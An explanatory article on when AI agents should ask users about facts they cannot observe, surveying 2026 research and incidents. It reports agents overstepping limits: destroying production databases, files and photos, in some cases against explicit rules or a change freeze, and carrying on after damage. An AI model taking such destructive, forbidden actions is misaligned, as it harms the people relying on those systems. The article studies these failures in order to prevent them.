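# When language-model agents should ask the user about facts they cannot observe

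## Facts about an environment that only a person can supply

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer by letting a language model choose actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or running a command. People now use agents on systems that other people depend on, such as company databases and shared code. The agent can look up much of what it needs to know about those systems, but some of it nobody wrote down. For example, an agent told to clear out an old database may find no record of whether customers still use it, although the engineer who runs the service knows. The agent can guess or ask. A wrong guess may destroy data that people need, while a question takes someone's time and delays the work.

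### How an agent learns about its environment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context (the text it works from), runs its tool calls and passes messages to and from the user. A tool call is output in which the model requests an action from the harness, such as running a command and returning the result.

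Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, a short note on the local machine and the user's message. The model then generates either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user, which may be a question, ends the cycle. In Bolin's example, the note on the local machine gives only the path of the working folder and the name of the command shell. The model knows from training how databases and file systems generally work, but anything else about this machine has to come from the instructions, the user or a tool. In a long session, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version,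 so details from early tool results can be lost.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulating environments with language models, describes in symbols how an agent interacts with its environment. At step t the environment is in state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁. The agent chooses each action based on the history so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which does not include the state itself. In the paper's example, deleting a file changes the state but may return no informative output.

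Environment state means the condition of the systems the agent acts on, whether or not the agent can see it. Two states can differ in a way that matters and still produce the same history. For example, if a database with live customers and one without them return identical output to every command the agent can run, the agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning over that output.

### Three kinds of missing information

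An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to carry it out correctly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as underspecified when the known facts are compatible with more than one answer. In a guessing game, for example, knowing that an animal can swim leaves both penguin and dolphin possible. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, where it is unclear what the user means.

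Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old customer tables from a database. The agent may not know which tables exist or when anyone last changed them, but it can query the database to find out. It also may not know which tables the user counts as old, which is a matter of preference or intent that, as Anthropic notes, only the user can settle. And it may not know whether some service still reads those tables on behalf of real customers. This is a human-held fact about the environment if some person knows it and the agent has no tool that can establish it.

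A user can settle a preference by stating it, but can be mistaken about a fact. If the user says that "old" means untouched for two years, that is what it means for this task. But a user who says that no service reads the tables may be honest and still wrong, and someone else may be the best person to ask. Defaults also work differently for facts. An agent that picks a sensible file format can change it when the user objects, whereas an agent that assumes a database is idle is relying on a guess that may be false.

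*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) presents 43 planning tasks built around such facts. An operator, who is either a person or a simulated user (a program that answers the agent in a person's place), knows facts that appear in neither the request nor the records. In one task, the records list a vehicle's deadline for returning to the depot as 11:40, but on that day it must be back by 10:00. A route that returns it at 11:00 fails even if the dispatcher likes the plan. Of the hidden items, 48% change a number, 25% add a rule, 18% make something unavailable, and 9% change the plan's goal, which is the only group clearly about what someone wants.

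Designers of agents often divide uncertainty into two categories. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish user-side uncertainty, which calls for a question, from world-side uncertainty, which calls for a tool. They count uncertainty as world-side if profiles, tools, policies, calculation or the conversation so far could resolve it, and as user-side if it depends on the user's own intent. Looking up a customer's reservation number is a typical world-side case. They classified 19,022 steps from a test in which agents handle requests to a shop and an airline, and put 89.1% on the world side and 10.9% on the user side. Neither category covers a fact about the world that no tool returns. This omission matters little in the test, because the simulated airline consists of little more than its database, but it means that the 89.1% figure can't be used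 to estimate how often a tool would suffice in a working company.

OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a version of the instructions for Codex's planning mode, makes the same division. The agent is to explore first for "discoverable facts" and ask early about "preferences/tradeoffs", which the prompt labels as not discoverable. Facts that only a person can supply fit under neither heading, but another line is broad enough to cover them. It allows questions about any information that exploration cannot uncover without changing something.

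Other researchers use a broader category that includes any gap only a person can fill. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "selective escalation" for recognizing, in the middle of a task, that exploration and inference cannot fill a gap and that someone else must. Its tasks mix questions about the state of a system with questions about what the requester means. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The results therefore apply to asking in general, and only partly to asking about the state of a system.

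An unwritten fact may still leave traces that an agent's tools can detect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied project conventions that they say exist only in developers' minds. In one project, programmers had to wrap every passage of text in a certain template before indexing it, and no document stated the rule. Their system still recovered this kind of knowledge by having an agent rewrite existing functions and compare the results with the originals. Whether only a person can supply a fact therefore depends on which tools the agent has. An agent with access to the company's traffic monitoring might find in one query a fact that another agent would have to ask the user about.

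### A database, a branch and a folder

An agent may be unable to tell by inspection whether a database is live, meaning that real customers depend on it. It can read the database's name, perhaps "shop_staging" (staging usually means a rehearsal copy of a service), and the connection string, which gives the server's address and the login name. It can also check the dates on the newest rows and, with the right permissions, list the programs currently connected. All of this is evidence, but it can mislead. A team that moved customers onto a staging database during an outage may never have renamed it. Fresh rows may come from automated tests, and real customers' names may come from last night's copy of the production data. Old rows are weak evidence that a database is unused, because one behind a yearly tax form can go untouched for months. The engineers who run the service would know whether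 the database is live, but the person who gave the agent its task might not, for example if they joined the company last month.

An agent that wants to delete or rewrite a branch, a separate line of changes in the version-control system Git, needs to know whether anyone else uses it. Git stores an author and a date with every commit, or saved set of changes. Suppose every commit on the branch carries the user's name and the latest is four months old. A colleague may still have copied the branch to a laptop and built two weeks of work on it, which won't appear in the shared repository until the colleague uploads it. A script might also build the weekly release from the branch without adding any commits. The author names can also mislead, since Git takes them from settings on the machine where someone made the commit, and two people sharing a machine can appear as one. Colleagues know how they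 use the branch, and the user knows whatever they have mentioned.

It is even harder for an agent to establish from inside the machine whether a folder holds the only backup of some data. The agent can see the folder's name and its file dates and sizes, compare the contents with files on every disk it can reach, and read the logs of any scheduled backup job. If it finds a second copy that is complete and readable, the folder is not the only backup. If it finds none, there may still be a copy on an external drive in a drawer, or in a cloud account for which the agent has no password. A log entry for a successful backup last night suggests that another copy exists, but only a trial restore would show that the copy works. The person to ask is whoever set up the backups, though that person's memory may also be out of date.

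### The closed-world assumption

Under the closed-world assumption, which the logician Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978, anything a record leaves out is false. People use this assumption every day, such as when they see no Sunday flight in an airline's timetable and conclude that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, anything the record leaves out is unknown. A local closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false only if the record is complete for that kind of fact. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a service that may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. The closed-world assumption implies that the service has no approval, while the open-world assumption leaves this unknown.

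An agent that finds no sign of other users in a branch's history may conclude that there are none. This assumes that any other user would have left a sign there, which is false. The history lists every commit on the agent's copy of the branch, so it can show that nobody else has committed to that copy, but it doesn't list everyone who uses the branch. A recent commit by a colleague is good evidence that the branch has another user, but no number of the user's own commits can show that it has none.

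Models vary widely in how well they follow such rules, even when the prompt states them outright. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this by giving six models 320 small cases, each under all three assumptions. In 192 of the cases, the right answer depended on the rule. The share of these that a model got right under every version ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. The errors went in both directions. When models had to choose an action, five of the six requested more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where a complete record already justified a refusal. In another part of the test, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from an incomplete source as proof of falsehood about 30% of the time, while three models never did.

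The first error leads to needless questions, and the second destroys work in the branch and backup examples. The test did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the models it did include ran no tools. It was also easier than real work in one respect, because an agent looking at a commit history has no prompt telling it which facts the history fully covers.

### What the agent can do

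An agent that lacks a human-held fact can look further, ask, state an assumption and go on, take a reversible step, or stop.

An agent can keep looking with little risk when its commands only read, and it may find that the fact was discoverable, as when it finds a second copy of the backup on another disk. But more searching cannot help once every remaining possibility is consistent with everything the tools can return.

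In a clarifying question, the agent asks for the missing information, as in "Does any customer-facing service still use shop_staging?" In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to allow or refuse an action it has already chosen. OpenAI calls this an approval request in its Codex glossary. A user who sees "Allow this command to delete four tables?" may click yes without considering whether the database is live. The value of a question depends on what the agent would do with the reply. The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the agent learns a fact first, and it is zero when the agent would rightly do the same thing either way.

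The agent can also make an assumption, state it openly, and carry on working. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. It gives the example of a traveler without a car who books a room based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumed driving. A stated assumption would have let the traveler catch the mistake before paying. Stating the assumption offers much less protection when the agent deletes a folder first and mentions the assumption in its closing summary.

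With a reversible step, the agent can do some of the work and still undo it later. For example, it can move a folder instead of deleting it, or save a second pointer to a branch's last commit before rewriting the branch. Such steps reduce the blast radius of a mistake, which is how far the damage would spread and how hard it would be to undo. Reversible steps can still cause harm, though. Renaming a table takes a moment to undo, but if the database is live, customers will see errors until someone restores the old name.

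Finally, the agent can skip the risky step, tell the user what it would need to know, and continue with the rest of the task. For example, an agent cleaning up a server can delete the temporary files, leave the backup folder where it is, and explain why.

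## Incidents in which an agent acted on a guess

During 2026, several developers reported that an agent had destroyed data because it was wrong about the system it was working on. The relevant details of each of the four incidents below are which fact the agent lacked, whether a tool could have shown it, whether a person knew it, and whether the agent asked. Most of the evidence comes from the people affected, but some comes from the agents, because users often ask them for an explanation afterwards. A model generates that explanation from the transcript and the user's question, like any other reply, so the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

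### PocketOS's production database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, the company had Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, working on what its founder, Jeremy Crane, called a routine task in the staging environment. Leib (2026) reported Crane's account for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live production database. The deletion took about nine seconds. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Crane wrote that the agent deleted the volume with a single call to Railway, which also removed the volume's backups.

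When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. No other evidence supports this account of its reasoning. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent held an access token with full permissions, so it could probably have looked up which services used the volume. Someone at PocketOS presumably also knew what the volume was for, but the agent didn't ask.

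Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's statement that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. The agent had reportedly ignored a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, so it needed to ask even if its guess about the volume was right.

Crane's customers lost access to their bookings during an outage of about 30 hours, and Crane at first believed that three months of reservations were gone. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. Cooper explained that the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that deleted volumes immediately, while newer routes delayed deletion. Railway's staff could have known about both the backups and the old route, but Crane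 apparently knew about neither. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," so if the agent had asked about backups, Crane might have given a reassuring but wrong answer.

### Alexey Grigorev's Terraform state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and machine learning. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune in March, reports that Claude Code wiped out the site's network, services and database. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes the incident step by step.

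Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list, so it can be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in the folder.

Grigorev wanted to add a second site and have it share the first one's network to save money. Claude Code advised a separate Terraform project, but Grigorev declined. He was using a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. The agent was running without permission prompts and started creating them before he had worked out why. He stopped it and asked it to delete the duplicates. He says he explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him the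 list first.

Meanwhile, Alexey Grigorev copied the real state file from the old laptop in a zip archive. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, so Terraform's list now included the live course site. The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev agreed because he thought the list still held only duplicates. In the comments under his post-mortem, someone who appears to be Grigorev says he saw the agent running the command and "was fine with it".

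Grigorev had said that the site was live, but he agreed to the agent's proposal without knowing that the state file had changed. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so the change was in its history, and a read-only Terraform command would have listed what the file now covered. Grigorev's account does not show whether the model had inferred what the new file meant. He probably would not have agreed if the proposal had mentioned that the file covered the production database.

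The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* retells the incident without the agreement. In its account, the agent ran the destroy command right after receiving the state file. Grigorev's interview is the better source on this point, particularly because he puts more of the blame on himself.

The deletion removed two and a half years of records. Grigorev expected to restore them from that night's backup, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, had deleted the backups along with it. The agent could also have looked up whether the automatic backups would survive, since Terraform has a setting that controls this. AWS still had a hidden copy and made it available to him after about 24 hours.

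### A live database used as a scratch copy

The account of the third incident comes from one developer's Reddit post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to July 28, 2026, and Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells it in detail for a Russian security news site. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. They connected the agent directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised.

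The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a scratch copy called a "shadow database", which it empties before replaying the project's past changes there. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. If so, the developer could easily have corrected it. But the agent may have known that the database was live and not known that Prisma would empty it, since the command's name suggests a harmless comparison and the developer had given the agent the live database to work on. In that case, the agent could have found the missing fact in the tool's manual. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, quotes the manual's warning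 against using one address for both databases because this might delete all the data. The developer might not have known this. One report in the incident database describes the developer as a self-declared "vibe coder", someone who lets a model write most of the code.

No account mentions the agent asking before it ran the command, and Prisma empties a shadow database without a confirmation prompt. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the project's outdated record of changes did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

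Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools, and Prisma has since removed the shadow database from its newest version. Prisma has a commercial reason to publicize that change, but the argument fits this incident well, since an agent or a person could make the same mistake with one wrong address. Madden also links to a case in which an agent asked to change one field deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. The agent could have read that file before it ran anything.

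### Links mistaken for folders

In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent was repairing software that analyzed historical prices of stock options. Most of the work went well, but one step was to rebuild a testing environment, and the old one contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those too. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarizes the TechRadar article and is not a separate account.

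The agent could have found the missing fact on the disk, because an ordinary directory listing in the Windows command prompt labels each junction and shows where it points. Asking the developer would have been less reliable. The developer might have forgotten the junctions, or never known about them if a setup script had created them. And if the agent had asked only whether it could delete the old testing environment, the developer would probably have said yes.

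The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, leaving its history unrecoverable, and there was no remote backup. The agent could have checked for a remote copy, since Git can list the remotes configured for a repository. Only the developer could know whether there was another copy on a drive somewhere, so it would have made sense to ask before a large deletion. Asking is less important when a folder really does contain only test files.

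Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of similar reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux says this mostly happened when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The agent could have printed the value of HOME before deleting anything.

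In other cases, the user had already supplied what the agent needed. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent afterwards admitted violating explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a case from early 2026 in which Nick Davidov used Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop. Davidov had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Asking Lemkin would have added little in the Replit case, because the agent already had his instructions and acted against them.

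### Anthropic's incident log

In the four main incidents, the agent could probably have used a tool to find most of what it needed to know. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior has clearer examples of facts that only a person could supply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the entries, including deleted branches in a shared Git repository, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to change the structure of a production database.

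In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the shared repository, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, a question of intent that the user could have settled. Whether colleagues still needed the shared branches was a separate question for people to answer, and the user might not have known.

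In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Clusters usually record who started each job, so the agent could have ruled out other people's jobs without asking. But if the user had two jobs running, only the user could say which one to cancel.

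Anthropic says that the incidents it lists came from overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the goal but took more initiative than the user wanted. It separates these from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how much its action could affect. Its examples are an agent that thinks a shared resource is only for testing, or that somebody else's branch is its own. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. An agent that deletes a shared branch may have overstepped a limit it understood, or it may have believed that nobody else used the branch. The command is the same in both cases. The difference matters for prevention because learning who uses the branch would correct the mistaken belief but might not restrain an overeager agent.

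The log covers use inside one company, and Anthropic has published only selected examples. To test its safeguards, Anthropic also collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. It says the set is small because each example requires a model to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Anthropic tested the same safeguards on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, but it collected the two sets separately, so 52 in 10,000 is not the rate of overeager actions.

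### A study of 290 public reports

The largest collection of such cases covers damage to files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, before three of the four main incidents above. They found 205 on GitHub, 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They removed duplicates and reports where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

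Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

In the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the most common problem was overwriting or otherwise changing files (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where a report made clear how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where it made clear whether the user could recover, 31% of the losses were easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. A user therefore can't count on the agent to notice a wrong guess in time to repair it.

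Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause, and a report could have several. The model contributed to 168, most often by doing something other than what the user wanted (130). One agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive, and another deleted all of a project's code when the user had asked it to remove only the files it had created. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an instruction, and in 28 of those the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session. The harness can drop a user's answer to a question in the same way.

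The harness contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, for example because a rule blocked one deletion command but not another with the same effect. Problems with the user's review of actions contributed in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Permission prompts may offer limited protection even when they are on, since Anthropic says Claude Code users accept 93% of them.

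The categories do not separate agents that lacked a fact from agents that had the fact and acted badly. A wrong deletion could be either kind of failure, so the study cannot show how many of these losses asking the user would have prevented.

The study also cannot show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions in which they didn't. Its 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the two products may differ in how many people use them, what people use them for, and where users complain. People are also more likely to write about a lost database than about a file they restored in a minute. Users have nothing to report when an agent guesses correctly, or when it asks, is told that the database is live, and leaves it alone.

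Public reports can also wrongly attribute an incident to an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of a reality show from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the tasks and count every run. One of them, UnderSpecBench, bases its tasks on real incidents.

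## What an agent can find out for itself

In most of the incidents above, the agent could have found the missing fact with a tool it already had. Checking first spares the user a question, and a tool is often more reliable than the user, who may have forgotten where a folder link points. But further checks eventually stop helping, and an agent that keeps checking wastes time and may still end up guessing.

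### Checking whether a database is live

Suppose an agent has to delete old customer tables from shop_staging, the example database above, and needs to know whether any live service still reads them. The easiest check is to search the project's code and settings for the database's address. If the settings for the customer website contain that address, the agent should treat the database as live and can stop checking. If the search finds nothing, a service may still get the address from a password store, or its code may be in a repository the agent can't open.

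Next, the agent can list the programs connected to the database. A connection from the company's web server would be strong evidence that the database is live. An empty list shows only that nothing is connected at that moment, and a billing job that connects for two minutes a month will almost never appear on the list. The agent's account can also limit what it sees. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, an ordinary account can see that other connections exist but not where they come from.

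PostgreSQL also counts how often programs read each table, and recent versions record the time of the last read. The agent should check these figures before it queries the tables, because its own queries change them. A nightly backup changes them too. If customers' requests go to a replica (a second server that keeps a synchronized copy), the main server's figures don't include those reads.

The hosting company's control panel may show which services use the database, if the agent has permission to look. Railway's chief executive thought the agent at PocketOS could probably have checked there.

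If these checks find only the nightly backup, the database may be abandoned. It may also be a fallback for the main database, or the source for a report that a partner company runs once a year. On an ordinary day, the agent may be unable to distinguish these cases with any of its tools, but someone on the team probably knows which it is.

So another check can help only if two environment states that fit the agent's history so far, hₜ, require different actions and the check would return different output in each. When no available check meets that condition, the agent has to stop checking and either ask someone or choose a step that is safe in every state that fits hₜ.

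The checks themselves must not cause damage. System administrators sometimes find out who uses a server by switching it off and seeing who complains, but doing this to a live database would cut off customers. A command can also change more than its name suggests, as the Prisma comparison command did when it emptied a live database.

### Agents that act before they look

Agents often skip checks that would have given them the answer. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. The agent orders everything in the cart, although one read-only call would have listed its contents.

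They examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini on two tests: AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They looked at what the agent knew when it took a "write" action, one that changes something. In an "incomplete" failure, the agent had never obtained a fact the action depended on. In an "overlooked" failure, the fact was already in the agent's history, but the action contradicted it. Of 30 failures on AppWorld, 11 were incomplete and 10 overlooked. Of 30 on ALFWorld, 8 were incomplete and 20 overlooked. These shares are rough because the samples are small and the labeling was automated, by a language model for AppWorld and a text-matching script for ALFWorld.

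Some failures came from incomplete checking. In one, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all apps, but it deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app stored it. In other cases, the agent found the right document but wrote code to process it without first looking at its format. Other failures came from overlooking facts the agent had already seen, which tended to be many steps back in the history or buried in long output. The loss of Alexey Grigorev's course site resembles these, since the agent had itself unpacked the file that added the live site to the list of resources Terraform managed.

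Jiang and colleagues' system, ACCORD, adds a check before every write. The harness pauses the agent and gives a second model the proposed action, the task and the history. The second model looks through the history for relevant facts and can make read-only calls to find others. If it approves, the action goes ahead. If it rejects the action, the harness adds the conflicting evidence from the environment to the main agent's history, without the second model's opinions, and the agent tries again.

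ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt, to survey the environment before starting and to inspect actual contents instead of guessing them. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the system.

| Setup | Regular tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Instruction to survey first | 61.9% | not reported |
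| Instruction to inspect contents | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the second model | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Surveying the apps at the start did not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't yet know which facts it will need, and that by the time it acts, the useful facts are far back in its history. They attribute most of ACCORD's gains to the check just before each write. But on the harder tasks, the two instructions alone account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, so a developer could get most of that benefit by changing the prompt. The second model matters more on the regular tasks, where it adds 6 of the 14.3 points.

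Stronger models gained too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder AppWorld tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B from 63.1% to 69.8%. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini improved from 70.6% to 78.0%. GPT-5-mini did worse on both tests when it criticized and revised its own proposed actions without new evidence. It often rejected good actions because of false assumptions about the environment.

The extra checks require additional model calls before every write. ACCORD also cannot ask a person, because its second model can only approve or reject. This suits AppWorld, where the apps hold the facts the agent needs. In the shop_staging example, the second model would run the same checks as the main agent and get stuck at the same point.

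### Remembered facts that are out of date

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an agent may think it has already checked a fact. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose notes include the line "branch_is_protected = false". That was once true, but the team has since protected the branch, so nobody may overwrite its history. The agent relies on the note and proposes a force push, a command that would overwrite that history. Looking up the branch's current settings would have shown that it was protected.

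To see whether agents rely on outdated facts in practice, the researchers sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to search for cases where the agent relied on an earlier fact despite evidence that it no longer applied, and something then went wrong. The search produced 60 cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. This shows that the problem occurs in real use, but the 40 cases are only candidates, and most of the sessions involve one family of agents.

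StateWise tries to correct such notes before the agent acts. It first finds the notes that matter by removing or changing one at a time and having the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the agent was relying on that note. StateWise then checks whether the note is still true. It runs a read-only command to check facts a machine can observe, such as a branch's protection setting, and asks the developer a specific question about anything only they can decide. It corrects a false note in the agent's permanent memory, keeps a record of the old version, and has the agent plan again. If it cannot determine whether an important note is true, it blocks the action.

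Peng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, including 25 where the right response was to stop. With accurate notes, the agent handled 80.7% of the tasks correctly and took no unsafe actions. After the researchers made one note false, it handled 38.7% correctly and took an unsafe action in 42.7%. Deleting the false note cut unsafe actions to 9.3% but raised correct results only to 45.3%, because the agent still lacked the fact. With StateWise, the agent started from the false note but handled 93.3% of the tasks correctly and took no unsafe actions.

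That is higher than the agent's score with accurate notes, so StateWise must do more than undo the planted error, and its other checks probably help. The corrections also lasted. In 32 series of four tasks, StateWise could fix a note during the first task, and in 90.6% of the series the agent then got all three later tasks right.

A general reminder to check helped much less. The researchers told the agent to inspect the current workspace and refresh its information, but let it choose when and what to inspect. It refreshed something in 105 of 150 runs and got 42.0% right. ACCORD's instruction to inspect contents had a larger effect, perhaps because an agent can tell that it needs to open a document it has no information about, while an agent that already has a note about the branch has no obvious reason to look again.

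The tests were simpler than real work. Each had one planted defect, simulated developers answered the questions, and StateWise had descriptions of the tools and a way to verify each kind of fact. Like the designs discussed earlier, StateWise has no category for facts that only another person knows, such as whether a colleague still builds releases from a branch. It would presumably leave such a fact unsettled and block the action, which is safe but doesn't help the agent find or ask the person who knows.

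### Picking the fact that matters

An agent can rarely check everything, so it has to work out which missing fact would change its plan. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this ability without tools or conversation. In its 7,500 planning tasks, a model sees only part of the starting arrangement of a set of toy blocks and has to rearrange them into a goal arrangement in as few moves as possible. It chooses one question from a list, or the option "No questions needed."

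In one example, the model does not know whether block d is on block b. This is the right question to ask because the shortest plan depends on the answer. Many other facts about the blocks may also be missing, but they don't affect the plan.

Li and colleagues call a set of facts sufficient if learning their values, together with the rules and what the model already knows, always determines the shortest plan. In each task that needs a question, the smallest sufficient set contains one fact, and the model has to find such a fact among an average of 46 options.

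Models from early 2025 did poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question in 47.3% of the planning tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview in 42.3%, GPT-4o in 24.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.5%. Claude rose to 34.0% when prompted to reason step by step. A simple search program that looked ten moves deep scored 93.9%. Planning itself was only part of the difficulty, because even on tasks Gemini could solve with full information, it picked the right question just 53.8% of the time.

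The models also rarely indicated that they lacked information. In another experiment, they could either give a plan or answer "not sure". The right answer was "not sure" in 41.8% of the planning tasks, but Gemini gave it in only 1.4%, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o in 0.7%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but there appear to be no published results on the planning tasks for the leading models of 2026. The closest successor, by Huang and colleagues (2026), extends QuestBench's logic and mathematics tasks to problems with several missing facts. Newer models usually noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. Even when told how many facts they needed, they seldom named the exact set if it contained two or more. An agent with this weakness might confirm that no program is connected to a database but not ask whether the team keeps it as a fallback.

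### Searching for something only the user knows

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep looking for something that no tool can return. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, for agents that search the web. Each question takes several steps to answer, and one to three of them are ambiguous.

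In one question, the user asks about a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award". Two Pathea games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the agent cannot find out by searching further which one the user means. If the agent asks, the user recalls that the game won a bronze prize at a particular independent games competition, which identifies it as *Sandrock*. If the agent picks *Portia* without asking, it can continue to the next steps with no sign of the mistake.

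Other questions leave out a date or a ranking criterion, or contain a mistake. One calls a country the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers made up. If the agent asks about it, the user says they misremembered and meant the "Land of Windmills", the Netherlands.

At each step, the agent can search, ask the user or answer. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the user and gives a prepared clue when the agent asks a relevant question. Timing matters because the agent may discover an ambiguity only after a search turns up two candidates. *InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of search agents, notes that commercial products asked for clarification once and did not interact with the user again after the search began.

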